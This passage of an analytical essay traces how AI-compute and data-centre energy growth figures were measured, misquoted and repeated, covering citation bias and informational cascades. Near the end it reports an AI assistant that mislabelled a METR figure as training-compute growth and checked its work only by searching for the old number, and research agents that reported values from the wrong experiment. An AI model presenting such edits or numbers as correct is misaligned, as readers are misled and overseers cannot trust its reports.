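Other analysts made the fixed-intensity error more directly, by scaling up old records of data centres' energy use in line with the growth in processing, as IFLScience explained. Eric Masanet and colleagues called such analyses simplistic in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), a paper in Science. They modelled the world's data centres in detail and found that electricity use rose only 6 per cent between 2010 and 2018, to 205 TWh, while computing grew by 550 per cent, as Axios reported in *Study* (2020).

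With computing at 6.5 times its starting level and the intensity of 2010, data centres would have needed about 193 × 6.5, or 1,260, TWh in 2018, six times what they used. The actual figures imply that energy per unit of computing fell to 16 per cent of its 2010 level:

6.5 × 0.163 = 1.06

Spread evenly over the eight years, computing grew 26 per cent a year and energy per unit fell 20 per cent a year:

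1.26 × 0.80 ≈ 1.007

Electricity use therefore grew by about 0.7 per cent a year. The two large rates almost cancelled, so a modest change in either would have changed the result greatly. If energy per unit had fallen by 10 per cent a year instead of 20, electricity use would have grown nearly 14 per cent a year and almost tripled by 2018.

"Computing" here means compute instances, a measure of how many applications the world's servers were running, according to AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020). IFLScience wrote that "computations" had risen by 550 per cent, but that is a different quantity, because an application on a newer server may do far more arithmetic. Masanet and colleagues separately estimated that a typical server's electricity use per computation had fallen by a factor of four since 2010. All these figures come from modelling, because nobody compiled official statistics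 on data centres' energy use. The team also warned governments and industry against complacency, according to Tasoff's *The World’s Data Plan* (2020).

### When demand did surge

The warning was justified. Extrapolating the growth from 2010 to 2018 would have given an estimate of about 216 TWh for data centres' electricity use in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the figure at 485 TWh in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The two estimates may be based on slightly different definitions of a data centre, but that could hardly explain why one is more than twice the other.

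Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast was also too low. Data Center Dynamics reported that US data centres used more electricity in 2018 than in any of the lab's scenarios, because its researchers had not foreseen the growth of AI servers. Berkeley Lab now estimates that US data centres' use rose from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023, which was 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity. Their use grew about 7 per cent a year until 2018, so Masanet's nearly flat world total was already a poor guide to the United States. From 2018 to 2023 it grew 18 per cent a year, slightly faster than the rate Huber and Mills's forecast had required, though from a much smaller base.

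The IEA found that data centres' electricity use grew 17 per cent worldwide in 2025, and that AI-focused data centres' use grew 50 per cent. In the United States, data centres accounted for around half of the increase in electricity demand that year, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in some places than in others. In Oregon, their share rose from about 3 per cent to 23 per cent in a decade, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). The IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts Virginia's share at about 25 per cent.

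AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If that rate held in 2025, they could have done at least 15 times as many tasks of the same kind, but major providers reported only three times as many active users. This comparison is rough, partly because training new models takes some of the electricity, but much of the difference probably comes from people giving AI tasks that use more energy. Generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A forecaster who measured the efficiency of one fixed task, however accurately, would have missed this change in the mix of tasks.

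In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. By November its World Energy Outlook had raised this to about 1,000 TWh, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). Berkeley Lab's latest *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 per cent of national electricity. On that path their share would pass 8 per cent in the late 2020s, about three decades after Mills said the internet had reached that level.

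Smith and colleagues' full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh. Their central estimate rose by 15 TWh when they assumed that more AI chips would be installed, and by 133 TWh when they assumed that AI servers would be busier and draw more power while idle. The comparison is loose because the two adjustments are not equally large, but uncertainty about how much energy each machine uses matters as much as uncertainty about how many machines there will be.

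Even estimates of current use differ. The Energy Institute, a professional body, estimates that US data centres used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, according to Canary Media. Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2023 was 176 TWh, which would have grown to only 284 TWh by 2025 at 27 per cent a year, the fastest rate the lab projected. Longer forecasts have varied more. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the research firm BNEF raised its projection of US data-centre demand in 2035 from 106 to 194 gigawatts in seven months.

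### Counting the same data centre several times

Utilities plan power lines and power stations partly based on how much capacity developers request. A developer who wants one data centre can apply to several utilities and build wherever a connection comes first. If each utility adds the full requested load to its forecast, a national total will include the same data centre several times. Suppose a developer applies to four utilities for one 500-megawatt site that would draw 300 megawatts at its peak. The four forecasts together would include 2,000 megawatts for that site, nearly seven times its true peak load. A utility that sees only its own applications can't tell which are duplicates.

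A constant rate of duplication would inflate the level of requests but not their growth rate, just as Coffman and Odlyzko's guessed shares of internet traffic cancelled out of their growth rate. But the rate of duplication is unlikely to stay constant, because longer queues give developers more reason to apply in several places. If developers go from two applications per data centre to four, requests double even though the number of data centres stays the same.

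Requests can overstate demand even without duplicates. The IEA notes that some projects will never be built and that data centres often ask for larger connections than they need at first, then fill up with servers gradually. In Britain, 140 proposed schemes would need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET, the engineers' professional body. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a set of slides from Berkeley Lab, Smith warns that a site's rated capacity can't be converted into the electricity it will consume. Developers in many places were proposing far more projects in the year to April 2026, but the IEA's central projection hardly changed because shortages of chips and electrical equipment limited how many they could build.

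### Inputs and outcomes in capability forecasts

Growth in an input is a poor guide to growth in an outcome unless someone has also measured the ratio between them. The World Economic Forum claimed that AI's computing needs double every 100 days. If each unit of computing always used the same amount of energy, AI's electricity use would grow twelvefold each year. The IEA found that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025.

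Forecasts of AI capability often start from training compute, which is also an input. Training compute for frontier models grows about 5x a year, while the best models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It would be risky to attribute the whole gain to compute, since developers also improved their algorithms and training data over the same period. If compute growth slowed, those improvements might keep scores rising at nearly the same pace, or they might slow too because researchers need compute to find them. A forecaster can't tell which from the two trends alone, and needs evidence from models whose compute and training methods varied separately.

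## An old trend repeated as current in AI training compute

The best-known growth rate for training compute comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which reported in May 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. That was roughly right for those years. Growth slowed at about the time the analysis came out, but people kept using the figure. It is also probably the origin of the claim, still online in 2026, that the computing power AI needs doubles every 100 days.

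### How OpenAI made its estimate

OpenAI's chart shows 15 systems, from AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning popular in 2012, to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were documented well enough to estimate that compute.

When a paper described the model fully, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. For other systems, it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' speed, which it usually assumed was a third of the theoretical maximum. Both methods can be used for AlexNet, which trained for five or six days on two graphics chips. The first gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the second gives 0.0058. One petaflop/s-day is about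 10^20 operations.

Some of the other estimates were much rougher. For Google's translation system, OpenAI had to account for a production model that used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times. That meant 10 to 100 times as much compute, so OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean, about 32. Overall, OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three.

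Errors of that size hardly affect the growth rate, because the total growth is so large. A 300,000-fold rise is 18.2 doublings. If the estimate for AlphaGo Zero was three times too high, there were only 16.6 doublings, and the doubling time was 3.7 months. If it was three times too low, the doubling time was 3.1 months.

The choice of systems matters more, because a chart of famous, unusually large training runs shows how fast the biggest projects grew and very little about AI computing in general. OpenAI wrote that compute per model "differs greatly from total bulk compute" and that most neural network compute went into running models rather than training them.

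OpenAI also changed the headline doubling time in its post slightly, from 3.5 months to 3.4. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, preserved the original wording, which also gave 3.43 months for the fitted line. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.5 months produces about 145,000-fold growth, while 3.4 months produces about 205,000-fold. The post also describes the trend as roughly a factor of ten each year, which would produce only 100,000-fold growth over the same period.

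Within a day, coverage began to drop the restriction to the largest runs. The headline of Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) applied the rate to AI as a whole, although the first paragraph explained that the analysis covered the largest models.

### What faster growth implied about progress

OpenAI presented the trend as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, also used it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, might be near. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Ben Garfinkel argued that the same data could suggest AGI was further away. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each doubling must have contributed less than they assumed. Such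 fast growth would also be harder to sustain.

Suppose AI gained 10 points on some scale in five years, entirely because of extra compute. Someone who believed compute doubled every two years would count 2.5 doublings and credit each with 4 points. If compute instead doubled every 3.4 months, there were 17.6 doublings, worth about 0.6 points each. If growth then fell back to a doubling every two years, the next five years would bring only 1.4 points.

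Garfinkel considered this the default reading, because people in other fields usually worry when inputs rise quickly. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on research while progress in developing new drugs has only held steady. In the best counterargument he discussed, AI needs a certain amount of compute to match human abilities. If developers can reach that amount before growth stops, faster growth gets them there sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. Garfinkel thought it would be very difficult to make every step of that argument convincing.

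Compute growth slowed, but the best models' progress has not obviously slowed with it. The gain of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index dates from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Garfinkel's prediction assumed no major change in how AI developed, and reasoning models were arguably such a change. His point about the data still holds, since a steep compute curve doesn't show how much each doubling of compute contributes to progress.

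### Measuring the trend again

In February 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, the group behind Epoch AI, estimated from a much larger set of models that training compute for notable models had grown about 4x a year since 2010, doubling every six months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a similar doubling time from Epoch's data, 5.6 months from 2010 to March 2023. Over those 13 years compute grew 350 million-fold. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so at least three-quarters of the doublings had to come from developers spending more.

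These estimates don't show that OpenAI was wrong, because they cover many models that were far from the largest. In 2024, Epoch AI made a fairer comparison by looking at models that were among the ten largest when they came out, and found strong evidence that growth in their training compute had slowed. Its best estimate for when the slowdown began was January 2018, four months before OpenAI published its analysis, with an 80 per cent confidence interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Another researcher, Lohn, had already used Epoch's data to find a slowdown after about 2017.

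OpenAI's rate was probably roughly right for the years it covered. Epoch found that compute for the largest models grew 6.9x a year between 2010 and June 2020. If it grew only 3.3x to 4.2x a year after January 2018, it must have grown roughly 8x or 9x a year before that, doubling about every four months. OpenAI's slightly faster rate could easily come from its different starting date and choice of systems. The main problem with the figure was that it had gone out of date, as the 100-day figure for internet traffic did in 1997.

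Epoch suggested a reason for the slowdown but was not confident in it. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware that already existed, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. OpenAI's account of the field's history is consistent with this. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Beyond about 10^22 operations, developers needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build.

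The estimated growth rate since 2018 depends on how the analyst fits the trend. Epoch estimated 3.3x a year with the two AlphaGo systems and 4.2x without them, assuming that the growth rate changed but the level of compute did not jump. When Epoch allowed a jump, the estimates rose to 4.4x and 4.8x. Over five years, compute would grow about 400-fold at 3.3x a year and about 2,500-fold at 4.8x.

The growth rate also depended on how Epoch defined a frontier model. Replacing its 2022 definition with the ten largest models made the trend noticeably faster, but using only the top model or the top 20 instead made little difference. Epoch recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary, partly because several other groups of models gave similar results. Training compute for the largest models grew about 5x a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7x at Meta, although the confidence intervals were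 wide.

Extrapolating the older rate would have greatly overestimated the compute used to train GPT-4. AlphaGo Zero, at 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, used about 1.5 × 10^23 operations in October 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model of March 2023 would have used 8.5 × 10^28 operations, about 4,000 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. A sceptic who expected a return to doubling every two years would have forecast about 10^24, which was 20 times too low. OpenAI was right to warn in 2018 against feeling confident that rapid growth was about to end.

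Epoch's current estimate of 5x a year since 2020 describes recent years much better, but the newest part of the trend is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models after early 2025 is limited. Epoch's dashboard gives a total increase of 10,000-fold, which would take 5.7 years at 5x a year. A trend that began in January 2020 would have reached that total in the autumn of 2025, over a year before the dashboard's latest update. If growth changed in 2026, the published rate may not show it yet.

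### The claim that AI computing doubles every 100 days

*Intelligent Computing*, the 2022 review by Zhu and colleagues, has the 100-day figure in its introduction. It gives this as the doubling time of the computing power "required for AI", which it projects to increase more than a million-fold over the next five years. Zhu and colleagues cite no source for either number, and the two don't agree. Five years is 1,826 days, or 18.26 doublings:

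2^18.26 ≈ 313,000

To grow a million-fold in five years, computing power would have to double every 92 days, or about three months. Garfinkel had rounded OpenAI's figure to three months in his post. Whoever made the million-fold projection may have done the same.

The review is more careful later, when it cites OpenAI's study for the 3.4-month doubling time from 2012 to 2018 and adds that a slowdown "may already be underway". The figure in the introduction is very probably the same doubling time, rounded down from 103 days, though no citation connects the two. The introduction also states the figure in the present tense and applies it to all the computing AI needs, so someone who read only the introduction would miss the dates and the possible slowdown.

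Even the review's later statement that the 3.4-month rate continued up to GPT-3 conflicts with its own numbers. The review puts the compute for the biggest model of 2020 at six million times AlexNet's, which is 22.5 doublings in a little under eight years, or one every 4.1 months. OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet and Epoch's for GPT-3 give a ratio of only about 640,000 and a doubling time of 4.8 months.

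*From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach to Heterogenous AGI* (2023) applies the 3.4-month doubling time to "each new AI model" over the past decade, then claims that it has fallen to two months since 2020. The same paragraph gives training compute of 341 million petaFLOPs for GPT-3 and 21 billion for GPT-4 (a petaFLOP here is 10^15 operations). That is a 62-fold increase between models released 34 months apart, which implies a doubling time of 5.7 months. If compute had doubled every two months, it would have grown 130,000-fold.

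The 100-day version reached a wider audience through the World Economic Forum. In April 2024, Beena Ammanath wrote in *How to manage AI's energy demand* that the computing power "required for sustaining AI's rise" was doubling roughly every 100 days. In July, Kemene and colleagues used almost the same sentence. Neither article names a source. Someone later updated the July article with a newer count of ChatGPT's users and a mention of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the 100-day claim was still there in July 2026.

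A University of Sydney page about AI and carbon emissions quotes the sentence and credits it to "July 2024 figures from the World Economic Forum". July 2024 is when the article came out, not when anyone measured the growth. If the figure comes from OpenAI's analysis, the data behind it ended in 2017.

Jassem's newspaper item gives no source for the 100-day figure, although it credits the Forum for a nearby comparison with Iceland's electricity use. Jassem probably took both from Ammanath, because the sentence between them is also hers, slightly altered. Ammanath wrote that a tenfold improvement in the "efficiency" of AI models could require up to 10,000 times as much computing power, which is puzzling because a more efficient model would normally need less. Jassem changed this to a tenfold increase in "AI model development", which is no clearer.

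Some recent writers use better figures. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* is loose about capabilities, but it specifies that its compute doubling time of five to six months applies to training frontier models between 2010 and 2024. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) repeats a figure from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. The article's summary replaces "notable" with "frontier", which does little harm because Epoch's 2024 estimates were 5.9 months for notable models and 5.0 months for frontier models.

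Space War also describes the pace as roughly four times Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Compute that doubles every five months doubles almost five times as often, but over five years it grows about 4,100-fold, while the transistor count grows less than sixfold. Readers who took "four times" to mean four times as much growth would greatly underestimate the increase in compute.

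### Training runs, installed chips and new sales

Besides being old, the claim about the computing power "AI needs" suggests all the computing that AI systems do, but OpenAI measured only single training runs. The supply of chips for all that computing has been growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Writers use "AI compute" for several quantities, and Epoch's estimates of them differ considerably.

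| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a frontier language model | Since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6x | 4.6 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| World's total AI compute capacity | 2025 | about 3x | 7.6 months |
| All computing power available to OpenAI | 2024 and 2025 | about 4x | 6 months |

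The chips sold in a quarter are easily confused with all the chips in use, and Epoch has made this mistake in its own headlines. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Luke Emberson reported that "total available" capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022. But according to the method quoted in a repost, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter. In October 2026, Epoch published a newer estimate under a more accurate title, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, in which Josh You gave a rate of 2.5x a year since 2024. Recent slowing doesn't account for all of the difference between seven and nine months, because the earlier estimate also covered the surge of 2023.

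Sales and total capacity grow at the same rate only if sales have been growing steadily for a long time. After a surge in sales, total capacity keeps growing faster than sales for a while. Suppose the world had one unit of capacity at the end of 2024 and three at the end of 2025, so two units were sold in 2025. If sales then grow 2.5x a year and no chips go out of use, sales in 2026 are five units and the total grows 2.67x, to eight. In 2027 the total grows 2.56x. If sales stayed at two units a year instead, total capacity would still grow by 67 per cent in 2026 and 40 per cent in 2027. A forecaster who saw only the total could miss that sales had stopped growing.

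Capacity estimates also depend on what counts as installed. Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if chips take three months to enter service, or 12 million if they take six.

Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the amount of work the world's chips could do when running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6x. Someone who used the raw computing figure to work out how many agents the world could run would underestimate the growth.

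Training compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips because the leading companies have been taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI capacity. Epoch describes these company estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

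Growth in spending accounts for most of the difference. The growth factor for computing power is the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in what each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5x a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49x as much performance each year:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

The largest cloud companies have been increasing their total capital spending by only about 70 per cent a year:

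1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

These results match the growth of training compute and chip sales, although the periods are not identical and the cloud companies' spending includes other things.

A company can't increase its share of the world's chips forever. In Epoch's example, two leading companies together have 20 per cent of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, they can keep quadrupling only if the total grows faster. Epoch calculates that this would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips.

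Doubling every 100 days for five years would produce about 100 times as much growth as the present trend in training compute, and about 3,200 times as much as the trend in chip sales. If all the computing power AI uses grew that fast, spending would have to grow about 8.4x a year, even with chip performance per dollar improving 1.49x a year. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. If it grew 8.4x a year, it would exceed total world output in a little over two years.

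## How repetition turns an estimate into an accepted fact

The writers who spread the claim that AI computing doubles every 100 days had not measured the growth themselves, and most cited no one who had measured it. Claims in many fields gain authority through this kind of repetition. The process is easiest to follow in medicine, where researchers can use databases of papers to trace a claim from one citation to the next.

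### How citations distort a claim

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the spread of a belief that β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed the belief and 675 citations between them. At least 200 articles described it as likely or established.

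Greenberg compared four papers whose data supported the belief with six whose data weakened or contradicted it. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory and had serious technical weaknesses. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. The supportive papers nevertheless received 94 per cent of the 214 citations, or about 50 each, while the critical ones received about two each. Greenberg calls this citation bias. The bias was against unwelcome results rather than rival researchers, since the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers had also written two of the neglected ones.

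Support also grew through papers that contained no data on the question, a process Greenberg calls amplification. He measured it by counting citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Suppose a review cites four experiments and ten later articles cite the review. The articles add ten citations and forty new paths back to the experiments, but no new evidence. Between 1996 and 2007, citations supporting the belief increased sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths increased 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 per cent of all paths.

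Greenberg's third process is invention, in which a citation changes what the source said. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as stating that the deposits come first. Nine of the 37 citations on this point were to papers that did not discuss timing. Another paper had found no trace of a related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited it as support for the belief, and within ten years those three citations had led to 7,848 citation paths. Similarly, a 1998 US Commerce Department report presented UUNET's estimate of traffic growth as a fact about the internet.

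Greenberg studied how the belief spread and did not test whether it was true. He also chose a case that mattered in his own specialty, so it may not be typical. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in the literature on a type of lung surgery, where an article questioning the operation received only two citations in a network of 72 studies. The bias was much milder in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that papers reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting none. In Greenberg's case, supportive papers averaged more than 20 times as many citations as unsupportive ones.

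Articles that cite a correction often affirm the myth it corrects. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing an academic myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth and 40 rejected it. The count may make corrections look less effective than they are, since readers who accept a correction may stop writing about the myth.

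### Citing sources nobody has read

Scientists often warn against carelessness with a story about spinach that they have not checked. In the story, a researcher in the 1890s misplaced a decimal point and made spinach seem ten times as rich in iron as it is, and German scientists discovered the mistake in the 1930s. In "Academic Urban Legends" (2014), Ole Bjørn Rekdal followed the references back and found neither the faulty measurement nor the correction, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing.

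The Chartered College of Teaching's *This is the new myth* describes how Rekdal, at one step in his search, traced Larsson's version of the story to an article by Hamblin, who had worded it differently and gave no references. Anyone who cited Larsson would have seemed to have a source, but the story could be traced no further than Hamblin's article.

Rekdal found similar carelessness in quotations of Katherine Frost Bruner, a former editorial assistant at the American Psychological Association. Bruner had written that an inaccurate reference is a worse sin than an incomplete one, and most of the authors who quoted this remark got her words wrong.

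A false attribution can last for decades if the claim matches what people already believe. Writers have long credited William Stewart, a former US surgeon general, with declaring that medicine had beaten infectious disease. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* concludes that he never promoted that idea. The legend began with second-hand accounts of a speech he had given more than two decades earlier. It was easy to believe because many prominent doctors had held that view. The 100-day figure for internet traffic was similarly believable because it had once been true.

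### Why sensible people copy each other

People can end up repeating a false claim even if each of them reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how, using a simple model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some private evidence and can see earlier people's decisions but not their evidence. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to follow the others regardless of her own evidence.

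Suppose several writers must decide in turn whether to repeat a growth figure. The figure is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each writer's own evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. The names below come from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey that uses a slightly simpler version of this model.

| Writer | Own evidence | Chance the figure is sound, given all the writer knows | Decision |
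|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | For | 70% | Repeats it |
| Bob | For | 84% | Repeats it |
| Carol | Against | 70% | Repeats it |
| Dan | Against | 70% | Repeats it |

Each piece of favourable evidence multiplies the odds that the figure is sound by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each unfavourable piece divides them by the same amount. Carol can tell from the first two decisions that Ann and Bob both had favourable evidence, which puts the odds at 49 to 9. Her own unfavourable evidence lowers them only to 7 to 3, so she repeats the figure anyway. Dan knows Carol would have repeated it whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her decision. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was.

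Ten repetitions that begin this way contain only two people's evidence, so the odds that the figure is sound stay at about 5.4 to 1. If ten people had each found favourable evidence independently, the odds would be (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. In the original 1992 model, a person whose total evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin instead of following her own evidence. Bob might then have repeated the figure because of a coin toss, so the first two repetitions together are worth only about 1.3 pieces of evidence.

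With evidence of this quality, cascades also start quickly, after an average of only three or four people have used their own evidence. If the figure is unsound, there is a 16 per cent chance that the writers will settle on repeating it, or 25 per cent in the coin-toss version. A hundred writers who could see each other's evidence would almost never make that mistake.

The model assumes that people's evidence is independent and equally good, that they see every earlier decision, and that they can only accept or reject the figure. Someone who publishes her own estimate of the growth rate reveals her evidence, and later writers can add it to theirs. People with nearly conclusive evidence can also break a cascade. Some network engineers in the 1990s had evidence that strong, but they kept quiet out of loyalty or commercial interest, motives the model leaves out. The model also assumes that writers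 have evidence of their own. Many people who repeated the internet figure had none, so they may have added nothing to the single company estimate they started from.

Real claims often survive much stronger contrary evidence than a cascade should in theory. In the example, one public piece of contrary evidence as good as Ann's would make the next writer consider her own evidence again. Yet executives were still using the 100-day traffic figure two years after Coffman and Odlyzko corrected it. The model assumes that everyone hears public news, but because of information viscosity, the correction didn't reach even AT&T's own managers. The model also assumes people know that later repetitions carry no information, whereas a real reader who sees a figure in ten places may take it for ten confirmations.

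### Who gains from a high or low figure

People may also repeat a figure because it benefits them. Greenberg points out that articles have to report something, and journals tend to reject negative results. The US National Institutes of Health, a major funder of medical research, expects a strong hypothesis based on the current literature, so a researcher who accepts the prevailing belief may have a better chance of a grant. Greenberg obtained nine funded proposals that discussed the amyloid belief, and eight of them contained citation bias or invention.

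Concern for reputation can also lead people to copy others. Scharfstein and Stein, two economists cited by Bikhchandani and colleagues, showed that a manager may copy an earlier manager's decision in order to seem more able. A forecaster has a similar reason to use the usual growth rate, because critics are less likely to single her out if everyone else was wrong too.

A high growth rate helps anyone who sells equipment for the expected demand or raises money to meet it. It can also help campaigners make a danger seem urgent, and it gives journalists a better headline. A low rate can help a company that wants to play down its electricity use or persuade regulators that they have plenty of time. AT&T's managers had reasons to want both, since high growth in internet traffic helped their budgets and low growth made their market share look bigger.

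The fact that someone benefits from a figure is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is wrong. Mark Mills had links to the coal industry, but Koomey's group refuted his figures by checking them item by item.

### How AI systems repeat old and misplaced figures

AI systems that search the web could spread corrections quickly, but they sometimes repeat outdated information instead. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and six set-ups of models that anyone can download. The questions covered 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. When the search results always included a page with the current fact, the models were right on 86 to 95 per cent of the plain questions they answered.

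Many of the errors came from answers based only on the short extracts in the search results. When a model opened no page, 6.4 per cent of its answers were out of date, compared with 1.3 per cent when it opened a page and cited it. With its normal web search, Luna opened no page in over half of its searches. In one test in August 2026, it cited an old article on PayPal's website to confirm that Alex Chriss was head of the company, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

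The difference could partly reflect which questions led the models to open pages. Walters and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 50 outdated claims about sport. One model, Gemma, accepted 14 of them when it had to find the right page itself and none when the page was in its prompt. A smaller model, Qwen, still accepted 8 when given the page in its prompt.

Citations can make these errors more convincing to readers who take the citation as proof. When Walters and colleagues asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with only 6 of the 694 citations for up-to-date answers. A reader who followed the link would usually have found the mistake.

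A model that searches the web can find the right page and still answer wrongly. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on difficult questions about changing facts. The best of them, GPT-5.4, got 70 per cent right. The leading models failed mainly because conflicting pages misled them after they had found the information they needed. The score is a poor guide to everyday use, because many of the questions came from a set whose creators had kept revising them until strong models failed, and newer models have since come out.

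Hu and colleagues also built a test that includes unreliable pages repeating an old fact under a new date, so a system that simply trusts the newest page would fail. The World Economic Forum's partly updated article with the 100-day claim is a real example of such a page. Outdated facts had even got into the researchers' own reference answers. About three-quarters of the errors they found there were answers that had changed since someone wrote them down.

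AI systems also attach real numbers to the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checked numbers in papers written by AI research agents against the agents' own files. Of 53 unsupported claims, 47 used a value that was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Adjusting for how the researchers had chosen the claims lowered the share to 81 per cent. In some cases, an agent reported the older method's score as the new method's. Such errors are hard to catch because someone who searches for the number will find it. The exact share is uncertain because one annotator changed a quarter of the labels when checking 20 claims a second time.

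For example, in November 2025 a course website's author asked an AI assistant to change every mention of the "AI doubling rate" from 3–4 months to 7 months and to cite METR, according to the log *Doubling Rate Correction* (2025). The old figure was OpenAI's for training compute, and the new one was METR's for the length of tasks that models can complete. The assistant made six changes, and three of the revised passages said that "AI training compute" doubled every 7 months, which METR had not measured. The assistant noted in the log that the two rates measured different things, but its final check was a search for remaining mentions of the old number.

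The mistake was easy to make because the site's FAQ defined "AI doubling rate" as the growth of either AI capabilities or computing power. One chapter had already applied OpenAI's figure to capabilities. The new number happens to be closer than the old one to the actual growth of compute. If training compute grows 5x a year, a doubling time of 3.4 months overstates five years of growth about 70-fold, while 7 months understates it about 8-fold.

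AI systems can also cite text that other AI systems wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A program that detects AI writing flagged about 16 per cent of 19,154 cited pages, with rates of 28 per cent for Copilot and 7 per cent for ChatGPT. The true share is probably higher, because the program missed almost a third of the articles in a test set from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

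An AI-written page may be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check. But if the page took its growth figure from the same article as everyone else, citing it repeats the figure without adding evidence. Tools that write research reports may add to the problem by relying on summaries. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found that Google's and OpenAI's tools drew mostly on survey papers and summarised content instead of the original sources. Papers in Greenberg's network had similarly relied on a few reviews.

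### When repeating a figure is reasonable

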